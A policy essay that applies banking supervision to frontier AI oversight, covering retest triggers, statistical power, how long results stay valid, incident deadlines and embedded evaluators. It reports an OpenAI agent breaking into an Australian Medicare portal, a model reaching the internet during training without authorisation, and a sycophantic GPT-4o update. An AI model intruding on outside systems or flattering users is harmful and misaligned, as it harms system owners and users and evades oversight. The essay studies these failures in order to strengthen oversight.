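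Such plans would cover less for general-purpose models than they do in medicine. An X-ray program does one task, and doctors can usually determine the right answer. A general-purpose model has no such limit on its uses, so a plan could include tests only for faults that somebody had thought of. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 would have passed the tests in a plan that didn't mention sycophancy. That update also combined several changes that had looked good separately, so a plan should require tests of the complete version that users will receive.

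### What each kind of trigger misses

Most of the possible triggers concern compute, capability, access or safeguards. An exception is the Code's broad test of whether an old safety argument still holds.

| Trigger | Example of a rule | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Retest when effective training compute doubles | Large training runs | Better harnesses, longer reasoning and cheap fine-tuning |
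| Capability | Retest after a set gain on fixed tests | Higher skill, whatever the cause | Changes in behaviour, and skills outside the tests |
| Access | Retest before adding users or tools, or publishing the weights | More opportunity for harm with the same weights | New weights in an existing product, and access nobody authorised |
| Safeguards | Retest when the developer loosens a filter or monitor | Easier misuse | Higher skill, and new attacks on unchanged filters |

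Compute is the easiest of these triggers to check, since a developer has to plan and pay for a large training run. It also gives notice before anyone can measure the finished model. But GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 37 points with a different harness and no further training. A compute trigger should therefore be only a minimum, and staying below it shouldn't excuse a developer from other tests.

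Capability is closer to what a regulator wants to know. But measuring it requires a test, so the first check must be small enough to run on every version. It should consist mainly of tests of dangerous skills, because a broad index may barely change even when one skill improves greatly, as happened with GPT-5.2's abstract reasoning.

An access trigger suits decisions that are hard to reverse, above all the publication of a model's weights. It also applies when a developer connects an old model to email, payment systems or a company's code. It would not have prompted a new test of the model that reached the internet during training in September 2026, because OpenAI had never decided to give it that access. When access is unauthorised, the incident itself has to trigger the test.

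Safeguards can change more quickly than anything else in the table. When Anthropic loosened its filters for Fable 5.2, the change may have removed mostly false alarms, which would help customers. Only a new safeguard test could show whether it also let through a larger number of dangerous requests. Filters can also become weaker when attackers learn a new way around them, so a regulator needs to require a new test after a published attack as well as after a developer decides to change its safeguards.

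The sycophantic GPT-4o update would probably not have set off any of the four triggers. It needed little training compute and gave the model no obvious new skill, and OpenAI did not widen access or loosen a filter. The simplest remedy is to require a short test of behaviour for every new checkpoint released to the public, however minor the developer considers it.

### How many runs a retest needs

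A capability trigger is only useful if the test can detect the change. The two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview that completed a simulated attack in three and six of ten runs are a good example. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives the probability of a difference at least this large if both versions were equally good. If chance alone divided the nine successes between the versions, the probability that the later version would get exactly k of them is:

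P(k) = C(10, k) × C(10, 9 − k) / C(20, 9)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding the probabilities for six, seven, eight and nine successes gives 0.185, the 18 percent chance mentioned earlier. An equally large difference in the other direction has the same probability, so the p-value is about 0.37. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05.

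The number of runs needed for a reliable comparison depends on the size of the difference. If the true success rates are p₁ and p₂, with an average of p̄, the usual formula for the number of runs per version is:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The figure 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent significance level, and 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 30 and 60 percent, n is about 42 runs per version. Fisher's test is stricter than the method behind this formula and would need nearly 50. Smaller differences require many more runs; for rates of 30 and 40 percent, the formula gives about 356 per version.

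A rule that required a full evaluation only after a statistically significant change would often miss large changes when samples are small. If a model's true success rate rose from 30 to 60 percent, ten runs of each version would produce a significant result only about 12 percent of the time. The developer could then accurately report "no significant change" even though the success rate had doubled.

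A looser rule works better as a first check. The regulator could order more runs whenever the new version has at least three more successes than the old one in ten attempts each. If the true success rate rises from 30 to 60 percent, this rule catches the change about 60 percent of the time. If both versions have a true success rate of 30 percent, it gives a false alarm in about 11 percent of comparisons. That seems acceptable when a false alarm leads only to another 30 or 40 runs.

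The regulator could also require the developer to show that any increase is small, so that the regulator doesn't have to prove it is large. A developer who ran too few tests would then have a wide margin of error and fail to meet the standard. Under the usual rule, developers have an incentive to run fewer tests because doing so makes a finding of change less likely.

### Ten small updates

Suppose a regulator requires a full evaluation whenever an update raises a model's score by at least five points, and the developer releases ten updates that each add three points. If the regulator compares each version only with the one before, no update reaches the threshold, even though the final version scores 30 points above the version that was fully evaluated. On Epoch AI's index, that is about two years of progress at the recent rate.

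Comparing each version with the last fully evaluated one solves the problem. The first update is three points above that version and needs no full evaluation. The second is six points above it, so it needs a full evaluation and then becomes the new baseline. The regulator orders a full evaluation after the second, fourth, sixth, eighth and tenth updates. The developer cannot avoid a full evaluation by dividing a large update into small ones, because the points still add up.

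This method also makes real changes easier to detect. Suppose random error gives each score a standard error of two points. The difference between any two scores then has a standard error of about 2.8 points, however many versions came between them. A three-point step is hard to distinguish from that noise, but a 30-point difference is clear.

The releases from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 5 fit this pattern on a smaller scale. No single release changed the score on Epoch AI's index by as much as five points, but the total change was 6.6 points. If Opus 4.6 had been the last version with a full evaluation, Opus 5 would have triggered a new one.

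US medical device law has a similar protection. A company can often get a new device authorised by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a predetermined plan, the company must compare its own device with the version the FDA authorised before those changes, so that a series of planned updates cannot gradually move the standard.

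An AI regulator would have to make sure that the baseline remains available. Developers should keep the weights, harness and settings of the last fully evaluated version, even after they withdraw it from sale, so that when evaluators improve a test, they can run it on both the old version and the new one.

### Three levels of response

Together, these rules form a three-level scheme: no test, a partial retest or a full evaluation. The five-point threshold in the table is only an illustration. A regulator would need a separate threshold for each dangerous skill, based on how much an increase in the score adds to the risk.

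| Response | Changes that lead to it | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| No test | A return to a version that has already passed, a change to the product's appearance, or a fix that doesn't affect the model's answers or actions | Records the change and the hash of the weights |
| Partial retest | A new checkpoint, a looser filter, a new system prompt that affects refusals, or a minor addition to the model's tools | Runs a short test of behaviour and dangerous skills, plus tests of whatever changed, and compares the results with the last full evaluation |
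| Full evaluation | A new base model, a total gain of five points since the last full evaluation, a score at the warning level for a dangerous skill, publication of the weights, much greater freedom to act without supervision, or evidence that the last evaluation was wrong | Repeats the complete set of tests before wider release |

When a change fits more than one level, the strictest level should apply. A partial retest can lead to a full evaluation, so a developer only has to report the change and run the shorter tests, without predicting the update's effect perfectly. Updates made under a plan agreed in advance would still get a partial retest, but the developer would already know the tests and pass marks.

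OpenAI's response to the GPT-4o problem shows why the first level is needed. Restoring the previous version took about a day, and a compulsory test would only have prolonged the harm. The faulty update was a new checkpoint, so it would have needed a partial retest, which would have caught the fault only if the short behavioural test covered sycophancy. The emergency change to the system prompt falls between these two cases. A regulator could follow the banking agencies' advice on urgent use and let the developer make the change before retesting, provided the developer monitors the model closely and completes the retest within a few days.

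A developer could release most updates to a small share of users during the partial retest. That would be unwise if the update loosened a safeguard against catastrophic misuse, since one determined attacker among those users would be enough to cause the harm. If an update needs a full evaluation, customers can keep using the previous version until the new one passes. Withholding the new version is the closest equivalent to limiting a bank's dividends while the Federal Reserve considers its new capital plan, and it gives the developer a similar reason to cooperate quickly.

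Developers would initially decide which level applies, because a regulator couldn't review every change before it happened. They would have an incentive to choose the lowest level, so the regulator should pick some of the "no test" changes at random and run the partial retest itself. If it repeatedly found that a developer's changes belonged at a higher level, it could require that developer to get approval for its classifications until its record improved.

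## How long a test and its result can be relied on

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and failed in March 2023, before it had taken a single supervisory stress test. The rules gave growing banks years to prepare for their first test, which was too long for a bank changing as quickly as SVB. AI systems change even faster. By one common measure, the best may improve eightfold in a year. An AI regulator therefore needs a way to work out how long a test result stays useful. That period is much shorter for a result about a model than for one about the company that developed it.

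### A bank that outgrew its timetable

Two rules delayed Silicon Valley Bank's (SVB's) first stress test, according to the Federal Reserve's 2023 review of the bank's failure. A bank whose assets pass $100 billion by 30 September becomes subject to the stress-test rules on 1 January of the second year afterwards. SVB's parent company passed that threshold in June 2021, so the rules applied to it from January 2023. But banks in its category take the test only in even years, so its first test would have come in 2024. Its first stress capital buffer would have taken effect on 1 October 2024, 40 months after it passed the threshold. SVB failed in March 2023, 21 months after its parent passed the threshold.

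Yearly testing alone wouldn't have been enough, because the results of a 2023 test would have arrived at the end of June, more than three months after SVB failed. The main problem was the long phase-in. Under the rules in place before Congress and the Federal Reserve relaxed them in 2018 and 2019, the threshold for testing was $50 billion, and SVB would have been tested every year from 2020.

An earlier test might still have missed the problem. The supervisory test estimates losses in a recession, but SVB had put its customers' deposits into long-term securities that lost value as interest rates rose. Alarmed depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in one day. At the end of 2022, deducting the paper losses on securities classed as available for sale would have cut the company's CET1 ratio only from 12.1 to 10.4 percent, still more than twice the minimum. Kupiec (2023) argued to a Senate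 committee that SVB's ordinary regulatory reports made its condition obvious without a stress test.

A simpler check would have given earlier warning. Under the old rules, SVB would have had to hold enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The Federal Reserve calculated that it would have fallen short in every month from March 2022 to February 2023. Under the reduced requirement due to apply to SVB from late 2023, it would have passed every time, so even monthly checks would have given no warning.

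Supervisors were also slow to give up old results. The Federal Reserve found that they rated SVB's liquidity "strong" in May 2021, although their latest examination work dated from the previous autumn. In November they made six findings about basic faults in the bank's liquidity management, but staff doubted whether they could reasonably change a rating so soon after calling the firm satisfactory in July. From July 2022 SVB repeatedly failed the liquidity stress tests it had to run on itself, and its managers switched to milder assumptions. Supervisors spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

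The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance on assessing future risks as well as current financial indicators. An AI regulator could add a simpler protection by giving every favourable test result an expiry date, so that its staff would not have to justify re-examining the model.

### Calculating the interval

Suppose a measured skill doubles every D months. Over T months it grows by:

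Growth = 2^(T/D)

Now suppose a test shows that the skill would have to grow by a factor of m to reach a level the regulator considers dangerous. Setting the growth equal to m and solving for T gives the time until that margin is gone:

T = D × log₂(m)

If the measured capability doubles every D months, a twofold margin lasts D months, a fourfold margin lasts 2D, and an eightfold margin lasts 3D. Each further doubling of the margin adds only another D months.

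The best-known estimates of D come from METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. It pays skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to an AI agent's results to estimate the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time, called the model's 50 percent time horizon. This horizon is measured in human working time, and the agent usually finishes several times faster.

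*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. It reported a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The horizon may have doubled faster in 2024, every four months, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The table shows what each rate implies for a test result as it ages.

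| Age of the result | Growth if D is 4 months | Growth if D is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 21 months | 38 times | 8 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 10.8 times |

Under the old US calendar, the data behind a large bank's capital buffer are 21 months old on the last day the buffer applies. A bank whose loans grow by 10 percent a year takes more than seven years to double them. Even SVB, if it tripled over two years, took about 15 months to double. The AI trend is two to four times as fast as that growth, which SVB's supervisors failed to keep up with.

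Suppose a regulator using the formula wants to restrict any model that can complete 12-hour hacking tasks half the time, and the tested model can complete three-hour tasks at that rate. The limit is four times the model's result, so the developer's models would reach it in eight months if D is 4 and 14 months if D is 7. If the regulator chose 14 months and D turned out to be 4, the developer's latest model could handle tasks of about 34 hours, nearly three times the limit, before the next test. If it chose eight months and D turned out to be 7, the only consequence would be an unnecessary test. A regulator unsure of D should therefore use the lower value.

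Measurement error and the time needed for the next test shorten the interval further. If the true horizon could be as high as six hours, the regulator can count on only a twofold margin, or four months. A time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and the American government's reviews can take 30 days. A regulator that allows a month for the retest would have to begin it three months after the first result.

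METR's record offers a rough check on the two values of D. METR published o3's horizon in April 2025. Going from o3's 110 minutes to 16 hours is an 8.7-fold increase, which takes 12.5 months if D is 4 and 22 months if D is 7. On 8 May 2026, nearly 13 months after o3, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a notice that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. The timing of the notice suggests that the new model had reached that limit, which fits a doubling time of four months far better than seven. This is a single comparison, and METR had revised its tasks between the two dates, but it is a good reason to plan for the faster rate.

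### What the trend leaves out

METR's trend tracks growth from one model to the next. A model with fixed weights improves only when someone gives it better tools or prompts. The table therefore indicates how quickly a product can outgrow its test if the developer keeps updating it, but it probably overstates how quickly a result for one checkpoint goes out of date.

Some evidence suggests that results for unchanged models last fairly well. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 existing models with new tasks and new testing software, the results generally fell within the original margins of error. But METR was updating its measure, not testing how much a better harness could add. That gain can be large, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed, and nobody has a reliable doubling time for it. Using the frontier's D for an unchanged model is cautious, and a regulator could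 relax this assumption as it gathered results from repeated tests of the same weights.

Progress is also less smooth than the formula implies. A developer's best model may stay the same for three months and then improve threefold on the day of a launch. A margin that should last eight months on average can disappear in one release, so a new model still needs a test before release. The interval limits how long the regulator waits when nobody has reported a change.

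Task length by itself is a poor measure of danger. METR mainly uses self-contained software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear criteria for success, and its earlier work found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In other fields it found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. A four-hour horizon on software is therefore weak evidence of whether a model could help someone culture a virus. The harm a skilled model can do also depends on its access and safeguards. A regulator would need to measure D separately for each dangerous skill it cares about, and it may not yet have enough comparable results to do this for biology.

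Another difficulty with the 50 percent standard is that an attacker who can try many times doesn't need a model that succeeds half the time. In METR's tests, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker would gain from repeated attempts on that last group, but for many tasks just beyond a model's ability, more attempts of the same kind would probably achieve nothing.

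### When the test itself wears out

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5 percent of them. In September 2026, 14 months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent. Epoch AI had corrected the problem set in between, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections are unlikely to explain most of such a large rise.

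A test gives little information about a model's ability when scores are this high. In the logistic model behind Epoch AI's capability index, the information from one question is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. This is 0.25 when p is 50 percent and about 0.023 when p is 97.6 percent, so an evaluator would need nearly 11 times as many questions to measure a model that scores 97.6 percent as precisely as one that scores 50 percent. The test was also fairly imprecise when it was new and the score was 5 percent, which gives a figure of 0.0475. It was most useful somewhere in the middle of those 14 months.

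METR's limit of 16 hours has a similar cause. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, an evaluator needs some tasks that the model usually fails. The tasks in METR's original set ran from one second to 16 hours, so once a model can do most of the longest tasks, the result is only a lower bound. The interval formula then can't be used, because a regulator that doesn't know a model's current horizon can't tell how much margin remains.

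The same formula gives the remaining life of a test if m is the test's ceiling divided by the best model's horizon. If that horizon is four hours and the ceiling is 16 hours, the test will last eight months at the faster rate. A regulator should order harder tasks well before then, since they take longer and cost more to prepare. Timing one person on a 32-hour task takes most of a working week, and every doubling of the ceiling doubles that work.

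Evaluators may also fall behind for lack of staff. As of August 2026, METR had added no new model to its chart since 8 May. It listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models without a published horizon, and explained that limited capacity can force it to skip releases.

Replacing a test also weakens the link to earlier results. METR carried over only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available to the public, some would have needed major changes to the testing software, and some had never been close to the frontier. If developers had to keep old versions, evaluators could still test withdrawn models.

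### The intervals in current rules

Three American states now have laws for frontier AI developers, and all three set more precise intervals for a company's paperwork than for tests of its models.

| Law | Company's procedures | Information about models |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Review of the safety framework at least once a year | Report with each new or substantially modified model; summaries of risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
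| New York, RAISE Act | The same yearly review; disclosure statement renewed every two years | The same reports and summaries, but the state must agree to any other schedule |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same yearly review; independent audit every year from 2028 | Report with each new or substantially modified model |

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It requires a developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. If the developer materially changes the framework, AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) gives it 30 days to publish the change and the reason for it.

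The three-month rule doesn't guarantee a new risk assessment or summary every three months. It requires a developer to summarize "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, but it doesn't say how often the developer must do one. The developer can also choose a different schedule by notifying the state in writing, provided the schedule is reasonable. If it moved from three months to twelve, the growth between summaries could rise from 1.7 times to eight times at the faster rate. New York's requirement that the state agree to any other schedule is a clear improvement because it prevents a developer from lengthening the interval by itself.

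Neither law specifies how long a model's result stays valid. A report published at launch stands until the developer substantially modifies the model, even if new tools or attack methods have made the assessment obsolete. Each developer must at least explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so outsiders can compare an update with that definition. In New York, a large developer that fails to follow its framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to the State Senate's bill text.

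The Californian law also has a small version of SVB's problem. Its heavier duties fall on developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. A start-up that passed this mark for the first time in March 2027 would not count as a large developer until January 2028, and in those nine months the best models could improve nearly fivefold. This gap is less serious because basic duties begin as soon as a company starts training a model that uses enough compute, but only large developers have to publish their risk assessments. A rule based on revenue over the latest three months, multiplied by four, would cover fast-growing companies sooner.

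Legislators foresaw that their definitions would become outdated. According to AGORA's text of the law, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year from January 2027 whether to update them, including the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations that makes a model a frontier model. Annual review is probably frequent enough for a legal definition, since developers need to know in advance whether a law will cover them.

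New York's two-year interval applies to a disclosure statement that lists a developer's owners, addresses and contacts. The developer must renew it sooner if the model gets a new owner or the information changes materially. The long interval does no harm because the statement doesn't describe what a model can do.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The yearly audits begin a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the framework duties also start in 2028, and describes the three states' similar laws as a national standard in practice. The bill text from the Illinois General Assembly includes the yearly framework review, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists the reports on new and substantially modified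 models.

The Illinois audit has no counterpart in California or New York. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report. The firm describes the audit as an examination of model risks and mitigations, while Skadden describes it as a check on the developer's compliance.

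Findings about a company's compliance stay useful much longer than findings about the risk of its models. An auditor checking compliance could look at whether, for every model released during the year, the company ran the promised tests before launch, gave testers enough time and acted on the results. Those findings would still be useful a year later, because a company's habits change slowly. An auditor judging the risk of the models themselves would often be writing about products the company had already replaced. An opinion on Claude Opus 4.6, for example, would have been little help five months later to someone deciding whether to trust Opus 5. Illinois will get more from its audits if the auditors concentrate on compliance and use individual models as samples.

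The audit requirement starts almost 18 months after the governor's signature. In that period, the best models' time horizon would grow more than 20-fold at the faster rate and about sixfold at the slower rate. Some delay is reasonable, since few firms have audited an AI developer. But SVB's phase-in shows the danger of postponing every check until the most demanding one is ready. A regulator could start with short tests and notices of new models, which need little preparation, and phase in only the audits.

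### Anthropic's change of approach

Companies' own policies have come closer to setting an expiry date for a model's test result. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets the company's rules for testing and protecting its models. Its 2024 version called for a new full assessment when a model had about four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. At METR's faster rate, six months brings 2.8-fold growth, so the six-month trigger was reasonable for a model with at least a threefold margin. The EU's Code of Practice later set the same six-month interval for updating reports on the most capable models.

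Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, in force since February 2026, is a complete rewrite that centres on Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. One advantage is that a report can cover a company's models, safeguards and internal use together. But a trigger lets outsiders work out when an old result no longer counts, which is much harder with a general report. Anthropic could have both advantages if each Risk Report included the exact version tested and the date or change that would make the result invalid.

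### Expiry dates for models and companies

A regulator should set different limits for different kinds of result. The figures below are starting points that it could adjust with experience.

| Result | Longest time to rely on it | What should end it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a dangerous skill | As long as anyone uses those weights | Evidence that the test was faulty |
| The model lacks a dangerous skill | Six months, or less if the margin is small | A new checkpoint, a much better harness or a test that has reached its ceiling |
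| The safeguards resist misuse | Three months | A looser filter or a new method of attack |
| The company follows sound procedures | One year | A serious incident or a major change in who is responsible for safety |

A result that shows a dangerous skill stays valid longest because later progress can't undo it. If a model has broken into a simulated network, better tools will only make it more dangerous. Failing to find the skill is weaker evidence from the start, and it gets weaker as people learn to use the model better. Safeguard results should be relied on for the shortest time because attackers keep looking for ways around a filter after the testers have stopped.

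When a test finds that a model lacks a dangerous skill, the regulator would require a retest to start after six months or the interval from the formula, whichever is shorter, minus the time the retest takes. The model in the earlier example, which has a reliable margin of only twofold, would need its retest to start after three months. For a model with a sixteenfold margin, the formula gives 16 months, but the six-month limit would apply because nobody can be confident about D that far ahead. If the weights have not changed, the retest could be fairly small, using the best available harness and running only the tests of dangerous skills.

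The regulator also needs a plan for when a result expires before the next one is ready. It could stop the developer from adding users, tools or permissions until the new result arrives. Shutting down a product that thousands of businesses depend on would be excessive if nothing about it had changed. These restrictions wouldn't work for a model whose weights are public, so its margin at release would have to cover its whole useful life. If better tools alone doubled such a model's abilities every 12 months, a life of three years would require an eightfold margin at release.

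## Review after a model is in use

A test result can expire early only if someone notices the change or incident that should end it. Supervisors look for such events at large banks all year, using monthly and quarterly data and examiners assigned to each bank. AI regulators depend mainly on what developers tell them. Developers now have 15 days or less to report a serious AI incident, counted from when they discover it. In 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the company took about eight weeks to find out.

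### Bank supervision between stress tests

Large banks file yearly, quarterly and monthly data with the Federal Reserve in the FR Y-14 reports. The yearly report contains a bank's own projections of income, losses and capital under several scenarios, and explains its methods. The quarterly report covers its assets, capital and revenue, and the monthly report covers its loans in detail, according to the Federal Reserve Board. The Federal Reserve uses these data in the stress test, and the supervisors who monitor the bank from month to month use them too.

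The Federal Reserve Board's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that 35 companies spend 774,828 hours a year on the reports, or about 22,000 hours each. That is the full-time work of 11 people per company. A bank in the top regulatory category must start reporting on a type of asset once its holdings average $5 billion, or 5 percent of its Tier 1 capital, over four quarters. The Board doesn't remind banks when they pass the threshold. An AI regulator could copy this rule and require fuller reports on a model once its use passes a set level.

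The form changes slowly. The Board proposed its latest revisions in June 2024, and many take effect 30 months later, on 31 December 2026. An AI regulator would do better to ask for a few figures that stay meaningful from one model to the next, and to keep the power to request anything else at short notice.

Each of the largest banks also has its own team of examiners, who work there all year, often in the bank's offices. The law lets them inspect the bank's records and question its staff. If they find a serious fault, their agency can order the bank to correct it, fine the bank or remove its managers, whatever the last stress test showed. Regulators can still be slow to act, as they were before Silicon Valley Bank failed.

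### Monitoring how people use a model

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can log requests, filter them and look for suspicious patterns across an account. This can reveal problems that no test covered. Users try far more things than testers do, and they exposed the flattery in GPT-4o.

Dangerous requests are rare, so most of a monitor's flags can be wrong even if it makes few errors. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and its monitor catches 90 percent of those while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of the rest. It will flag 90 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a thousand is correct. The developer needs a second, more careful check before it closes an account or tells the police.

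A regulator could learn much without reading any conversations. A monthly return could list the checkpoints and safeguards in use on each date, the approximate number of users, the share of requests that the filters blocked, the accounts closed for misuse and the unauthorised actions by agents. If the share of blocked requests doubled while the filters stayed the same, the regulator would know to ask whether attackers had found something new. The return should also cover the developer's internal use, because the agent in the Australian case was internal.

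### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the safeguards usual in public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It then read parts of the program files and settings and created a small test file.

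| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 89 |
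| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute are told | 93 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 98 |

(It was already 19 June in Australia when the agent got in, so on a single clock the notice came after 83 days.)

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". But nobody outside OpenAI knew the damage was small while the flaw remained open. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia was also investigating why its own systems had missed the intrusion.

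Of the 84 days of delay, 55 passed before OpenAI knew what had happened. After the Hugging Face break-in, it began reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, and it found the incident in that review. A live monitor that flagged unexpected commands to outside servers might have caught it the same day.

OpenAI said it spent the remaining 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, but Services Australia needed only four days after reading the email to confirm the flaw. OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later. It also sent the email to a mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. An AI regulator would need a staffed contact point and a list of contacts in other governments.

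### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The EU's Code of Practice sets its deadlines by the type of harm, while the American laws start from a single category, the "critical safety incident".

| Rule | Incident | Time allowed for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
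| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

Under the Code, a developer must also update its report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. Since the first report can be incomplete, developers have little excuse to delay it.

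If counted from 12 August, New York's deadline would have expired on 15 August, the EU's five-day limit on 17 August and California's on 27 August. OpenAI's email came at least two weeks after the last of these. But it's doubtful that any of the three rules would have applied. SB 53 covers stolen weights or loss of control only if someone is hurt or killed. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. New York's amended law largely follows these definitions. The EU's category is broader, but a developer could argue that looking at some program files on a statistics website was not a "serious" breach.

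These definitions leave out the near misses that would be most useful to a regulator. A better rule would cover every case in which a model enters an outside system without permission, however slight the damage. It should also require the developer to warn the system's owner directly, because under all three rules the report goes to public authorities.

### Retesting a live model

Incident reports cover only failures that someone has noticed, so a regulator also needs to test the product while people are using it. The regulator should run some of these tests through ordinary customer accounts, so that the developer can't recognise them and treat them differently. Asking the same questions every month would show whether the model's answers had shifted when the developer hadn't announced a change.

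A clean result from a safeguard test is weaker than it looks. If each attempt to get past a filter succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives a simple upper limit on p:

p ≈ 3/n

If 300 attempts to attack a model all fail, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that the success rate is below about 1 percent. If 10,000 people each made one similar attempt, up to about 100 of them could still succeed. The regulator should spend part of each retest on attack methods published since the previous test.

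### Evaluators inside the companies

External tests can't show how a company trains its models, uses them internally or responds to warnings. For this reason, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for evaluators with the same access as employees. Earlier that year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took a partial step towards this by giving METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but the assessment covered only one month.

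On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By December the two companies' arrangements differed greatly in depth.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving six METR staff employee-like access. They have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to these in public without revealing what they cover.

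Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier will get more information and will not need approval to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR will examine misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within it. Apollo Research, in the four-month project described earlier, will look for signs that models covertly work against their developer. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, on how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar faults.

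Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". It can see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and it can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree. OpenAI also approves individual Transluce staff members, may request redactions and has barred Transluce from publishing results on internal-only models. In return, Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive an unredacted version of its findings.

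The restrictions on talking to staff are probably the most damaging. Mowshowitz points out that Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee outside the approved list approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report republished by Head Topics. An employee who thinks a manager is hiding something is unlikely to speak up under those rules. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

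### How they compare with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
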